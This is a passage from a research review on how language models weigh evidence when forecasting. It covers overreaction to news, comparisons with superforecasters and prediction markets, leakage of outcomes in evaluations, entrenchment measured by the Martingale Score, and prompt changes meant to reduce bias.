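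Their examples show three ways news can mislead a model. One question was whether the S&P 500 index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model answered "no" with 0.34, reasoning that the index was struggling to pass 6,000. After reading that the index was "flirting with 6000" and that strategists were raising their targets, it switched to "yes" with 0.54. If both figures are probabilities of "yes", the news snippets multiplied its odds by 2.3, even though they partly repeated what it had already considered.

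The second error was trusting rumours. A model gave a 15% chance that American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that described an increase to that level as "likely", it raised the chance to 65%. That multiplies the odds by more than ten, which would be correct only if such headlines were more than ten times as common when the tariffs later take effect as when they don't.

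In the third example, a model was asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. It read articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and answered the wrong question, so its error did not involve the weight of evidence.

In all three examples, news turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so the examples show how such errors happen but not how often. A 54% forecast also isn't unreasonable just because the event didn't happen.

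### Stronger models with search

Current models make better use of news. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. The models could search an archive and the web and choose which pages to read. The table converts the published accuracy index into Brier scores. Always answering 50% would score 0.250.

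| Model | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Every model did better with search, and models that read more pages generally gained more. Kimi K3 was among those that read the most and had the largest gain, while Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained much less. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show that any one of them would improve by reading more. Still, we would expect the opposite pattern if each extra article simply pushed forecasts up, as seems to have happened with the small models.

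Search also improved the calibration of all eight models except Qwen3.6-35B. Wang and colleagues sort the forecasts into ten bands and measure the average gap between the forecasts in a band and the share of those events that happened. With search, the gap was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's gap is about as small as this test can detect, because with 287 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were well spread out would have a gap of 5 or 6 points by chance.

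However, the gap has no sign, so it does not show whether a model's forecasts were too high or too low. It also does not show whether they were too extreme, as they would be if the model exaggerated the evidence. Wang and colleagues could check both with their existing data by comparing the average forecast with and without search and by sorting the changes by size.

Wang and colleagues also counted the questions on which the models together did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Search corrected 41 of these and left 76 uncorrected, while 11 others fell below that baseline only with search. In one case, several models gave more weight to a launch date circulating on social media than to a newer official statement. Based on a few representative cases, they suggest that the models gave more weight to how specific a report was than to who issued it and when. If this tendency is general,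 it would lead models to overestimate likelihood ratios, since a rumour can include an exact date as easily as an announcement can.

Other models have had more mixed results from searching. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested ten models from 2025 and early 2026 on 150 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, at five points in each market's life. Search reduced every model's overall error, and all ten did better with it on questions about the economy, but seven did worse on politics. Without search, GPT-5.2's squared error on politics was almost the same as the market price's, but with search it was 48% larger. Each category contained only 30 markets, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

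### Comparisons with people and markets

Forecasts are often judged against those of "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters with AI systems. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems.

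Critics have criticized both sides of this comparison. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The company manages many superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price on questions taken from prediction markets. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August 2026, 442 did worse on those questions than the price they had been given, and none clearly did better. A program that ignored the news and copied the price would therefore have outscored most of them on those questions.

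A live contest avoids the first problem. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with AI systems on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat the team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point gap is far too small to be significant, but four of the professionals still did better than every individual AI system. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

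How well models do against market prices depends on when they forecast. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 with search had a squared error 17% smaller than the market's just after a market opened, but 83% larger just before it closed, by which time traders had absorbed most of the news. Wang and colleagues compared their newer models with Polymarket prices on 54 questions. Every model did worse than the market without search. With search, six of the eight came close to it and the best three were slightly ahead.

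The best systems are now very good forecasters, but their scores reveal little about how they weigh evidence, because a score also depends on the quality of the prior and the search. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live test that removes differences in search by giving every model the same news. If the researchers also asked for a forecast without the news, they could measure how much the same articles changed each model's forecast.

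### How far a forecast moves per article

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* measures how small models change their forecasts in response to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos matched Metaculus questions with news items that appeared shortly before users commented, which gave them 1,613 pairs. They asked models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for a forecast before and after seeing each item, and compared the change with the change in the average human forecast. They conclude that the models often adjust their forecasts in the right direction but by too little.

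The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. On the study's 1-to-10 scale, models could not express a rise from 60% to 65%. But any change in the human forecast, however small, counted as a movement, so a model that sensibly kept its forecast unchanged would be marked wrong. The measures of size are squared differences, which don't show whether a change was too large or too small. When Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the largest model's agreement with the human forecasters rose from 34% to 49%.

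Their most useful result on overestimation is that the two larger reasoning models became less accurate when shown the whole series of news items instead of just the latest. With the whole series, one of them, based on Qwen, wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the human forecast had not moved, compared with 221 when it saw one item. Lu and Zhang's models also raised their forecasts when given more articles, although the methods were different.

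The average human forecast is also an imperfect standard, because people can overreact or underreact to news. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) has the same limitation, since it compares changes in models' ratings with changes in people's ratings in an experiment with headlines. GPT-5.2's ratings shifted by amounts closest to people's, while a Gemma model's shifted less than people's and a Llama model's shifted more. The experiment measured how closely each model imitates people, so it can't show which one weighs headlines correctly.

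Researchers have not yet published a comparable figure for the strongest models of late 2026. To get one, they could give a model one article at a time and compare its forecasts with how often the predicted events happened after similar articles in the past.

### Leaked outcomes

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often ask models about past events and restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date, but these restrictions let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the date, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. Forecasts based on pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, while those based on pages with serious leaks scored 0.10.

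An old article can leak later information if the website updates it without changing its date, or shows current headlines beside it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a page dated January 2024 that mentions the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even when a page contains no later information, its appearance in search results can be a leak, because search engines rank old pages by what matters now. A search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 returns articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date had no special connection with it until 2023.

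Leaks are especially harmful to a study of exaggerated evidence because they reward exaggeration and could make over-inference look like skill. Suppose the correct forecast from an article that doesn't reveal the outcome is 41%, and a model that gives the article too much weight forecasts 74%. If the search has favoured articles that turned out to point the right way, the 74% forecast will usually score better.

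Researchers can avoid leaks by using pages saved before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang dated each article by when a crawler collected it, not by the date printed on it. Leaks could not explain their main result, because leaks improve scores and the news made theirs worse. Wang and colleagues ran their models on an archive of saved pages alone, and the models still achieved about four fifths of their gain from search. They also had another model screen each web page without seeing the question or its answer, and it withheld 16% of the pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used four layers of checks and still found leaks in about 1.5% of the remaining search results.

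A model's training data can also include the outcome. Li and colleagues treated events from 30 June 2025 onwards as too recent to be in any of their models' training data, but they also report that Claude Sonnet 4.6's data ran to January 2026. The later data doesn't seem to have helped it much, since it scored 0.189, while Claude Opus 4.1, with data only up to March 2025, scored 0.183.

Neither kind of leak is possible when questions are about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore sees no risk of contamination in ForecastBench, which uses such questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview from August 2026, gives leaks as a reason to distrust claims that models have beaten superforecasters on past events.

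### Vivid evidence and diagnostic evidence

Evidence is vivid when it is concrete, emotional or easy to picture, regardless of how diagnostic it is. Suppose a health authority may close a hospital this year, and 15% of hospitals in the same position close. One newspaper prints a table showing that a third of the hospital's beds are empty. Another prints an interview with a nurse who walks through a dark ward past rows of stripped beds. If each kind of report is twice as common for hospitals that close as for those that stay open, both have a likelihood ratio of 2, and either should raise the forecast from 15% to 26%. A forecaster who goes to 26% after the table but 40% after the interview is reacting to vividness.

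This test works only if the table and the interview have equal likelihood ratios. Comparing one patient's story with a survey of a thousand patients would mix the effect of vividness with the effect of neglecting sample size. When the ratios are equal, diagnostic expectations predict the same exaggeration for both, so if people or models react more to the interview, the difference needs another explanation.

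Nobody seems to have published such a test of language models. The closest experiment, in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), gave models the same new results either as a count or written out one by one. The count had more influence. When the proportion in the new evidence rose by 10 points, the estimate from Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, rose by 8 or 9 points if the evidence was a count and by 2 to 5 points if it was written out. People are said to do the reverse and prefer individual cases to statistics. But a bare list of results is hardly vivid, and it may have had less influence simply because a long list is harder to add up.

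### Pleasant images and risky choices

Irrelevant images test vividness more cleanly, because their likelihood ratio is one. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that pays either $10 or −$10. A good stock pays $10 three times out of four, and a bad one pays it once in four. The models did not know which type they had, but they saw each payoff after choosing.

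Each payoff has a likelihood ratio of exactly 3 or 1/3. If the probability that the stock is good is q, its expected payoff is 10q − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when q is above 80%. From even odds, one high payoff raises q to 75% and a second raises it to 90%, so a model that maximizes expected payoff would choose the stock only when high payoffs outnumber low ones by at least two.

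Before each choice, models saw an image, such as one of a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described what the image brought to mind. They were told that it was unrelated to the investment, but they still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones. Their stated probabilities that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to Bayes' rule. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models.

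Zheng concludes that the images affect how a model turns its beliefs into choices, not the beliefs themselves. The order of the questions casts some doubt on this. In the main experiment, the models gave their probabilities last, after the choice and the new payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, the images influenced the probabilities too. So the images may affect whatever answer comes next, and the probabilities in the main experiment may have been accurate partly because new, relevant numbers appeared between the image and the probability question.

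The effect also seems to work through the model's own description. When Zheng controlled for how positive that description was, the image no longer had a significant effect on the choice. A program that summarises articles before forecasting could be influenced in the same way, since a cheerful or gloomy summary would stay in the prompt, though Zheng did not test this.

### Stories, urns and worthless clues

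In people, irrelevant details can also weaken beliefs without favouring either side. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, told participants about a series of thefts with two suspects. In each of ten rounds, participants received a clue and gave the probability that one of the suspects was guilty. Each clue had a 45% chance of naming the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of naming the innocent one and a 25% chance of naming neither, so a clue that named a suspect had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One irrelevant detail in the story was that an artist had sketched both suspects from witnesses' descriptions, but the portraits looked very much alike.

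A second group solved the same problem with coloured balls from an urn, where a white ball was the worthless evidence. A third group read the theft story but, instead of each worthless clue, saw a message that there was no new information. Participants knew all the probabilities, and more accurate answers earned more money. The table shows how the 379 participants responded to worthless evidence, which should not have changed their answers.

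| | Story with clues | Urn | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer | 76% | 64% | 62% |
| Average change (percentage points) | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Participants who tended to reset to 50% | 37% | 22% | 9% |

Many people went back to exactly 50%, even when the earlier clues clearly favoured one suspect. Suppose the clues pointing to the first suspect outnumber those pointing to the second by two, so the correct probability is 69%. Someone who resets to 50% after the clue about the sketches will go up to only 60% if the next clue points to the first suspect, when the correct answer is 77%. Albertazzi and colleagues found that people did, on average, continue from 50% in this way, so the earlier evidence no longer affected their estimates.

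In Grether's equation, a reset is a prior weight of zero combined with a likelihood ratio of one. It is therefore an extreme case of base-rate neglect, triggered by evidence with no diagnostic value. Neither over-inference nor diagnostic expectations can produce it. The story alone did not cause it either, because people who read the same story with "no information" messages hardly ever reset.

Resets might explain part of the change in forecasts when Lu and Zhang added balanced articles. Qwen with the prompt about base rates forecast 39% on average, and the articles moved that average 7 points towards 50%. Resets are a less likely explanation for ordinary Qwen, whose average was already 49% and still rose by almost 4 points.

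The theft experiment would be easy to repeat with language models because it consists entirely of text and the likelihood ratios are exact. As with the decks of cards, the researcher would need to prevent the model from calculating the answer. If the model drifted towards 50% after each worthless clue, it would be making the same error as people. If it became more certain of the suspect it already favoured, it would be making a different error. If it moved towards "guilty" whichever suspect the question named, it would be treating any detail as support, as the small models seem to have done with the news.

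## Underreaction and beliefs that do not move

Most of the errors in the last three sections moved a forecast too far. Other researchers report the opposite error, in which language models keep their first opinion or become more confident in it without good reason. This error is harder to detect because a forecast should hardly change when the evidence is weak. Researchers therefore check whether changes across many forecasts follow a predictable pattern.

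### The martingale property

A rational forecaster does not expect his next revision to raise or lower his forecast on average. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance, but expects the evening weather report to raise that to 70% on average, already has reason to say 70%. His forecast may still move a long way in the evening, as long as the possible rises and falls average out. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

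He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a test for language models. They fit a line through many pairs of beliefs:

change in belief = constant + M × first belief

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and a rational forecaster's score should be zero. Suppose a model starts at 80% on half of its questions and at 20% on the rest. If it then moves to 83% and 17% on average, the changes differ by 6 points and the first beliefs by 60, so the score is 0.1. He and colleagues call this pattern entrenchment. If the model's final beliefs instead don't depend on its first ones and average 50% in both groups, the changes average −30 and +30 points, and the score is −1.

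The table shows the scores of some judges from earlier sections. Each judge starts with correct beliefs and then sees one piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 or 1/4.

| Judge | Average belief after starting at 80% | Average belief after starting at 20% | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Never changes his mind (c = 0) | 80% | 20% | 0 |
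| Under-inference, c = 0.5 | 82% | 18% | +0.06 |
| Over-inference, c = 1.5 | 77% | 23% | −0.11 |
| Base-rate neglect, b = 0.5 | 71% | 29% | −0.30 |
| Ignores the base rate (b = 0) | 61% | 39% | −0.64 |

A judge who never changes his mind gets the ideal score of zero, so the measure can detect drift towards the first opinion but not a failure to update. Either over-inference or base-rate neglect can make the score negative. The judge who ignores the base rate scores −0.64 instead of −1 because evidence about probable things usually supports them, and his new beliefs therefore stay related to his old ones.

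### First opinions that grow stronger

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. They also judged opinions posted on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views. A separate model scored the models' belief after each reasoning step. These are the scores per step when the prompt contained no special instructions.

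| Model | Forecasting | Online debates | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Every score is positive, and all are statistically significant except GPT-4o's on forecasting. At a score of 0.1, beliefs of 20% and 80% move 6 points further apart with each step, so the drift can become large over a long chain of thought. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was less prone to this drift than the other models.

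He and colleagues also tried a critical prompt, which told the models to consider that they might be wrong, and a one-sided prompt, which told them to argue only for their existing belief. On forecasting questions the average score was 0.018 with the critical prompt, 0.031 with no instructions and 0.062 with the one-sided prompt. The prompts had no such consistent effect on the other two kinds of question. Across all prompts, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews with the one-sided prompt, even though that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. The published average for paper reviews, 0.086, appears to leave out the minus signs, and including them gives 0.057.

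The drift was associated with worse forecasts. Model and prompt combinations with a score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would earn, while those with a score of about 0.04 had Brier scores worse than 0.25. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish this link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

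### Arguments from the other side

In another version, two copies of the same model debated each question from opposite sides. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, so the opposing arguments seem to have stopped the drift. But on paper reviews the average score was 0.14, higher than for ordinary reasoning. The two averages are hard to compare because a debate turn may contain more argument than a chain-of-thought step, but debate clearly did not remove entrenchment on paper reviews.

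A debate is also a poor guide to how a model weighs contrary advice. An opponent who has to argue against a forecast will disagree whether or not it is right, so his disagreement has a likelihood ratio of one and only his arguments can be evidence. Disagreement from an adviser who is free to agree is itself evidence. If the adviser is right 80% of the time and says "no", a forecaster who independently reached 80% should fall to 50%, because the advice divides the odds of 4 to 1 by four. Falling only to 75% would be underreaction, and falling to 20%, the adviser's own view, would be overreaction. An experiment can distinguish underreaction from overreaction only if the model knows how often the adviser is right.

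### Whose beliefs the score measures

In the main experiments, GPT-4o scored the beliefs. It was told to read the reasoning as an independent observer and give its own probability after each step. The Martingale Score therefore measures how the text changes a reader's beliefs, which may differ from those of the model that wrote it. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who did the same task on about 20 problems each. This shows that readers broadly agree about the text, but not that the model that wrote it holds the beliefs they infer.

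The judge also received all the steps in one prompt, with a blank to fill in after each. It was supposed to use only the steps up to each blank, but it could see the conclusion. If the conclusion pulls the early ratings halfway from 50% towards it, a text that ends at 80% will seem to start at 65%, and one that ends at 20% will seem to start at 35%. These apparent changes of +15 and −15 points give a score of +1, even if the writer's opinion never changed.

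A positive score can also come from good reasoning. Suppose a model first gives probabilities of 75% and 25% where the correct ones are 80% and 20%, then reasons further and gets both right. Its score is 0.2. The score does reflect a flaw in the first belief, since a rational forecaster would not have started with numbers so close to 50%, but the reasoning repaired that flaw. The scores' link with worse forecasts suggests that this is not the main explanation.

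More fundamentally, the models received no new evidence while they reasoned. The reviews of a paper, for example, were in the prompt from the start. He et al. say they studied only how models handle their own reasoning and leave new outside evidence for later work. Their results are good evidence that a long argument tends to strengthen the view it begins with, but they do not show that models resist new evidence.

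### New results from experiments

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, did supply new evidence. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten rounds to find the best combination of ingredients for a reaction, or the best variant of a protein or other molecule. In each round, the model chose a few combinations to test, then saw the measured results. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning and estimated how likely the tested model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination.

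The Martingale Score was negative at every step, which indicates the opposite of entrenchment. This was true whether the prompt named the chemicals, replaced their names with labels such as "ligand 1", or disguised the whole problem as a choice among cars, trees and birds. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones, and Akke and colleagues infer that the first results replaced most of the models' prior beliefs.

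Random errors by the judge could also produce a negative score. If the judge reads a belief of 70% as 75%, the recorded belief is too high and the next recorded change is too low, which lowers the slope. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with similar errors, the score was −0.035. To correct for this, Akke and colleagues estimate the slope using the previous reading of the belief, which has a separate error. With this correction, the simulated score was 0.002 and the real models still overreacted.

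He and colleagues made no such correction. Their average score for step-by-step reasoning on forecasting questions was 0.037, so errors of the same size would have hidden about half of the entrenchment. But the correction assumes the judge's errors are independent across readings, which is doubtful when one judge fills in all the blanks at once.

Akke and colleagues confirm their result with a test that Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised. It compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a yes-or-no question with probability p,

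movement = sum of 2 × (change in p)²

uncertainty = 2 × p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, the total movement in his beliefs equals, on average, the fall in his uncertainty. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80% has a movement of 0.18, and his uncertainty also falls by 0.18, from 0.50 to 0.32. If he goes to 80%, back to 50% and up to 80% again, his movement is 0.54 for the same fall in uncertainty, a sign of overreaction. If he rises to 80% through 60% and 70%, his movement is only 0.06, a sign of underreaction. The five models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell.

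A rational learner also tends to learn most at the start, so the large first update is not necessarily an error. The judge may also mistake a changed plan for a changed opinion. A model that writes about trying a new solvent in the next round may not yet think it is the best one. Akke and colleagues also calculated beliefs from the combinations that the models chose and got similar results, but sensible exploration would change those choices too.

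The two studies need not conflict, because the models with entrenched beliefs had only their own reasoning to use, while the other models received new measurements. Akke and colleagues also mention an earlier card experiment in which language models overreacted to weak evidence, as people do.

### Updates that shrink during a game

Later updates may be too small even if the first is too large. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play repeated games against opponents of an unknown type. In the simplest game, the prompt gave how often each of two types chose action A or B, which fixes the likelihood ratio. For example, if one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type.

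The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also estimated those beliefs with a probe, a simple formula that predicts the opponent's type from a model's internal numbers. They compared each change in the log odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. For Llama, the slope of this comparison, which acts as the evidence weight c, was close to one in the early rounds and later fell below it. Updates also shrank in other games and models. The correlation between actual and correct updates, which is the coherence coefficient from an earlier section, fell too. For the beliefs estimated by the probe, it had dropped by more than half by round 10, or by the third turn in a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor.

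One possible cause is that the models judge by proportions, the same mistake that the urn problem invites. In the game, the twentieth A should double the odds just as the second did, but it hardly changes the share of rounds in which the opponent played A. A model that matched this share to the two descriptions would update less and less as the game went on. Representativeness, in the older sense of resemblance, would then cause underreaction. Sobotka and colleagues could test this by comparing games of different lengths in which A has the same lead over B.

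The probe may exaggerate the decline. An imperfect probe tends to give probabilities that are too far from 0 or 1, so it may miss late changes in beliefs that are already close to certainty. But the correlation also declined for the models' stated beliefs, which do not depend on the probe.

These results contrast with Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, where some small models still reacted strongly to the latest flip after dozens of earlier ones. In that experiment the coin changed halfway through and the models predicted the next flip, whereas here the models had to identify a fixed type. Fan, Liang and Peng found a similar difference in people.

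### Expectations from newspaper articles

The best-known claim that a language model underreacts to economic news comes from Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*. Bybee took 300 articles a month from *The Wall Street Journal* between 1984 and 2021 and showed GPT-3.5 one headline at a time. The prompt asked whether the news would increase or decrease a quantity such as consumer prices or the S&P 500 index, and allowed the answer "uncertain". Bybee then calculated

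expectation = ("increase" answers − "decrease" answers) / ("increase" answers + "decrease" answers)

For 11 of 13 economic series, this number rose and fell with professional forecasters' revisions. Using a version of the error-revision regression, Bybee reports that GPT-3.5's expectations underreact, as the forecasters' consensus does. When GPT-3.5 rated the news as good for a series, the outcome tended to be higher than the professionals had forecast, with a correlation of 0.14 across the series. The professionals' forecast errors had a similar correlation with their own revisions, at 0.12.

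However, the errors in this regression are the professionals' errors. A reader who understood every article perfectly would also predict them, because the professionals had not fully used the news. The result shows that GPT-3.5 picked up information that the consensus forecast was too slow to reflect, and it would be the same if GPT-3.5 weighed that information correctly. GPT-3.5's own errors cannot be calculated because a surplus of "increase" answers is not a forecast of inflation in percent. GPT-3.5 also saw each headline on its own, so it had no earlier forecast to revise.

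The stock market results suggest overreaction. *The Ghost in the Machine* (Bybee, 2023), a later version of the paper, reports that the model's expectations were higher after a year of good returns, with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.17 for a survey of individual investors. Both sets of expectations were negatively related to future returns. In a video for Chicago Booth, Bybee traces the error to the model's explanations, which treat good news about profits as a reason for prices to rise in future, although prices should already have risen when the news came out. The prompt's wording may have encouraged this, because the question was how the news would affect the index, not how much of that effect was still to come.

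Chaudhry (2025), an economist who discussed the paper, proposes ways to measure the model's prior and its response separately. Headlines about celebrity gossip contain no information about the economy, so if the model must answer "up" or "down", its answer should reflect its prior. Headlines that combine high past returns with falling profits, or the reverse, would show which of the two drives its forecasts.

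### Simulated forecasters and live estimates

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) had models play individual members of the American survey. The prompts included a forecaster's background, the economic data available at the time and the median forecast from the previous survey. Removing the background raised the average error for economic growth by 4–15%, removing the data raised it by 8–37%, and removing the previous median raised it by 53–757%.

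The simulated forecasters evidently relied heavily on the real forecasters' median from three months earlier. If that median was slow to reflect the news, their forecasts would be too. But the median also contains information that the prompt did not otherwise supply, so relying on it may have been sensible. These figures measure accuracy, and only the models' own errors and revisions could show whether they underreacted.

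Live estimates can move quickly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four models search the web every hour and estimate economic figures that had not yet been published. GPT-5's estimate of American inflation for March 2026 stayed around 2.7% until 8 April, then jumped to about 3% within hours, close to the figure later published. A report that day showed a large fall in petrol stocks, and the central bank warned of higher inflation in its minutes. The researchers chose this example afterwards, so it shows that such a model can respond promptly but not that it usually does.

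Zhao and colleagues later compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a team of agents built on the same model, in which one agent researched the figure and another checked it. They measured how far each estimate differed from economists' consensus, in units of the usual surprise for that figure.

| | Average departure from consensus | Share in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.97 | 38% |
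| Team | 0.26 | 54% |
| Actual figures | 0.62 | – |

A good forecast should vary less than the outcome, because part of every surprise is unpredictable. The team's departures from the consensus could therefore be smaller than the actual surprises without being too small. If the size of a surprise is unrelated to whether the team guessed its direction, the average surprise in the direction the team chose was (0.54 − 0.46) × 0.62, or about 0.05. By this rough estimate, even the team departed too far from the consensus. The single model got the direction wrong more often than right, so repeating the consensus would have been more accurate.

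### Hedging towards 50%

A forecaster can also respond to all the evidence and then report a number too close to 50%. Suppose he always halves the distance from 50%, so that he says 65% when he should say 80%. His Martingale Score is zero, because he shrinks his first beliefs and his revisions by the same factor. The error-revision regression detects the hedging. When his forecast rises from 50% to 65%, the event happens 80% of the time. A 15-point upward revision therefore goes with an average error of 15 points, and the slope is +1.

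The remedy is to move forecasts away from 50% by raising the odds to a power above one. A power of 2 turns 67% into 80%, since odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1. This helps only if events forecast at 67% happen more often than that. It would not have corrected the small Qwen model in Lu and Zhang's news experiment, whose forecasts were too high both above and below 50%.

Averages often need such a push away from 50% even when no individual forecaster hedges. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each sees a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Both correctly say 75%, so their average is 75%, but the two pieces together give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, which is the result of squaring the odds of the average. If both had read the same article, 75% would already be right and the push would make it too high. Five runs of one model on the same articles are closer to this second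 case, so their agreement is a poor reason to push their average further from 50%.

### When models move too much or too little

Models tend to update too much when new figures or articles appear in the prompt, especially on the first update. The biochemical experiments fit this pattern, as do the forecasts that followed the latest value of a series and the small models that raised their forecasts after a search. The pattern is less certain for retrieved news, because stronger models use such news well and the size of their updates is unknown.

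Models are more likely to update too little late in a long interaction, at least when they have to identify something fixed, such as an opponent's type. When a model keeps reasoning without new evidence, its belief tends to move further in its original direction. Averaging forecasts based on different evidence also produces too little movement, while a single model's estimate is more likely to move too far, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

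These conditions used different models, tasks and strengths of evidence. The newest of these models, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. A direct test would give one model the same piece of evidence in the first round and in the twentieth, with the same prior odds, and compare the two updates.

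## Changing the prompt or the form of the question

Changing the question is the easiest way to correct a model's error, because any user can do it. Researchers have told models to be rational, warned them about particular biases, asked them to calculate, presented the numbers differently and combined several forecasts. The models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so a prompt that helped then may be unnecessary or useless with a current model.

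### Instructions to be rational

Bini and colleagues added one sentence to the start of each prompt, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Across twelve models and ten questions about beliefs, the share of rational answers rose by 3.3 percentage points, which is significant only at the 10% level. Asking the models to answer as ordinary retail investors made no significant difference on these questions.

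The gain may be small because expected utility concerns how to choose once the probabilities are known, not how to work them out. Some models also had little room to improve. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, for example, already gave only rational answers to the problem about Jack. The average includes questions on sample size, anchoring and overconfidence as well, so it doesn't show whether the instruction helped with base rates.

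Bini and colleagues then combined the instruction with useful information, but only for three questions about risky choices. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article on how people make such choices, with advice to avoid people's mistakes, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20. Bini and colleagues suggest information overload as the reason. Another possible reason is that describing the human answers makes a model more likely to give them, even when the prompt advises against it. Neither result shows that extra information would harm judgments of probability.

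### Warnings about a particular bias

Chen and colleagues tested both an instruction to be rational and a more specific warning on GPT-4o's six-month stock market forecasts, which were scored from −1 for a fall to 1 for a rise. With the ordinary prompt, each extra point of return in the latest month raised the score by 0.092. The correct increase was close to zero, because that month's return had no significant effect on what the market did next.

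Asking GPT-4o to analyse the data and consider an appropriate model reduced the effect to 0.076. A general instruction to avoid human biases did little. The most successful prompt, which GPT-4o helped to write, explained that investors tend to expect recent trends to continue and that these expectations predict returns badly. It also asked whether the latest returns were likely to reverse or persist. The effect fell to 0.062, a reduction of only about a third, even though the prompt described both the error and its correction. Even that reduction may not reflect a better reading of the returns, because a model that answered "no change" more often would also respond less to every past return.

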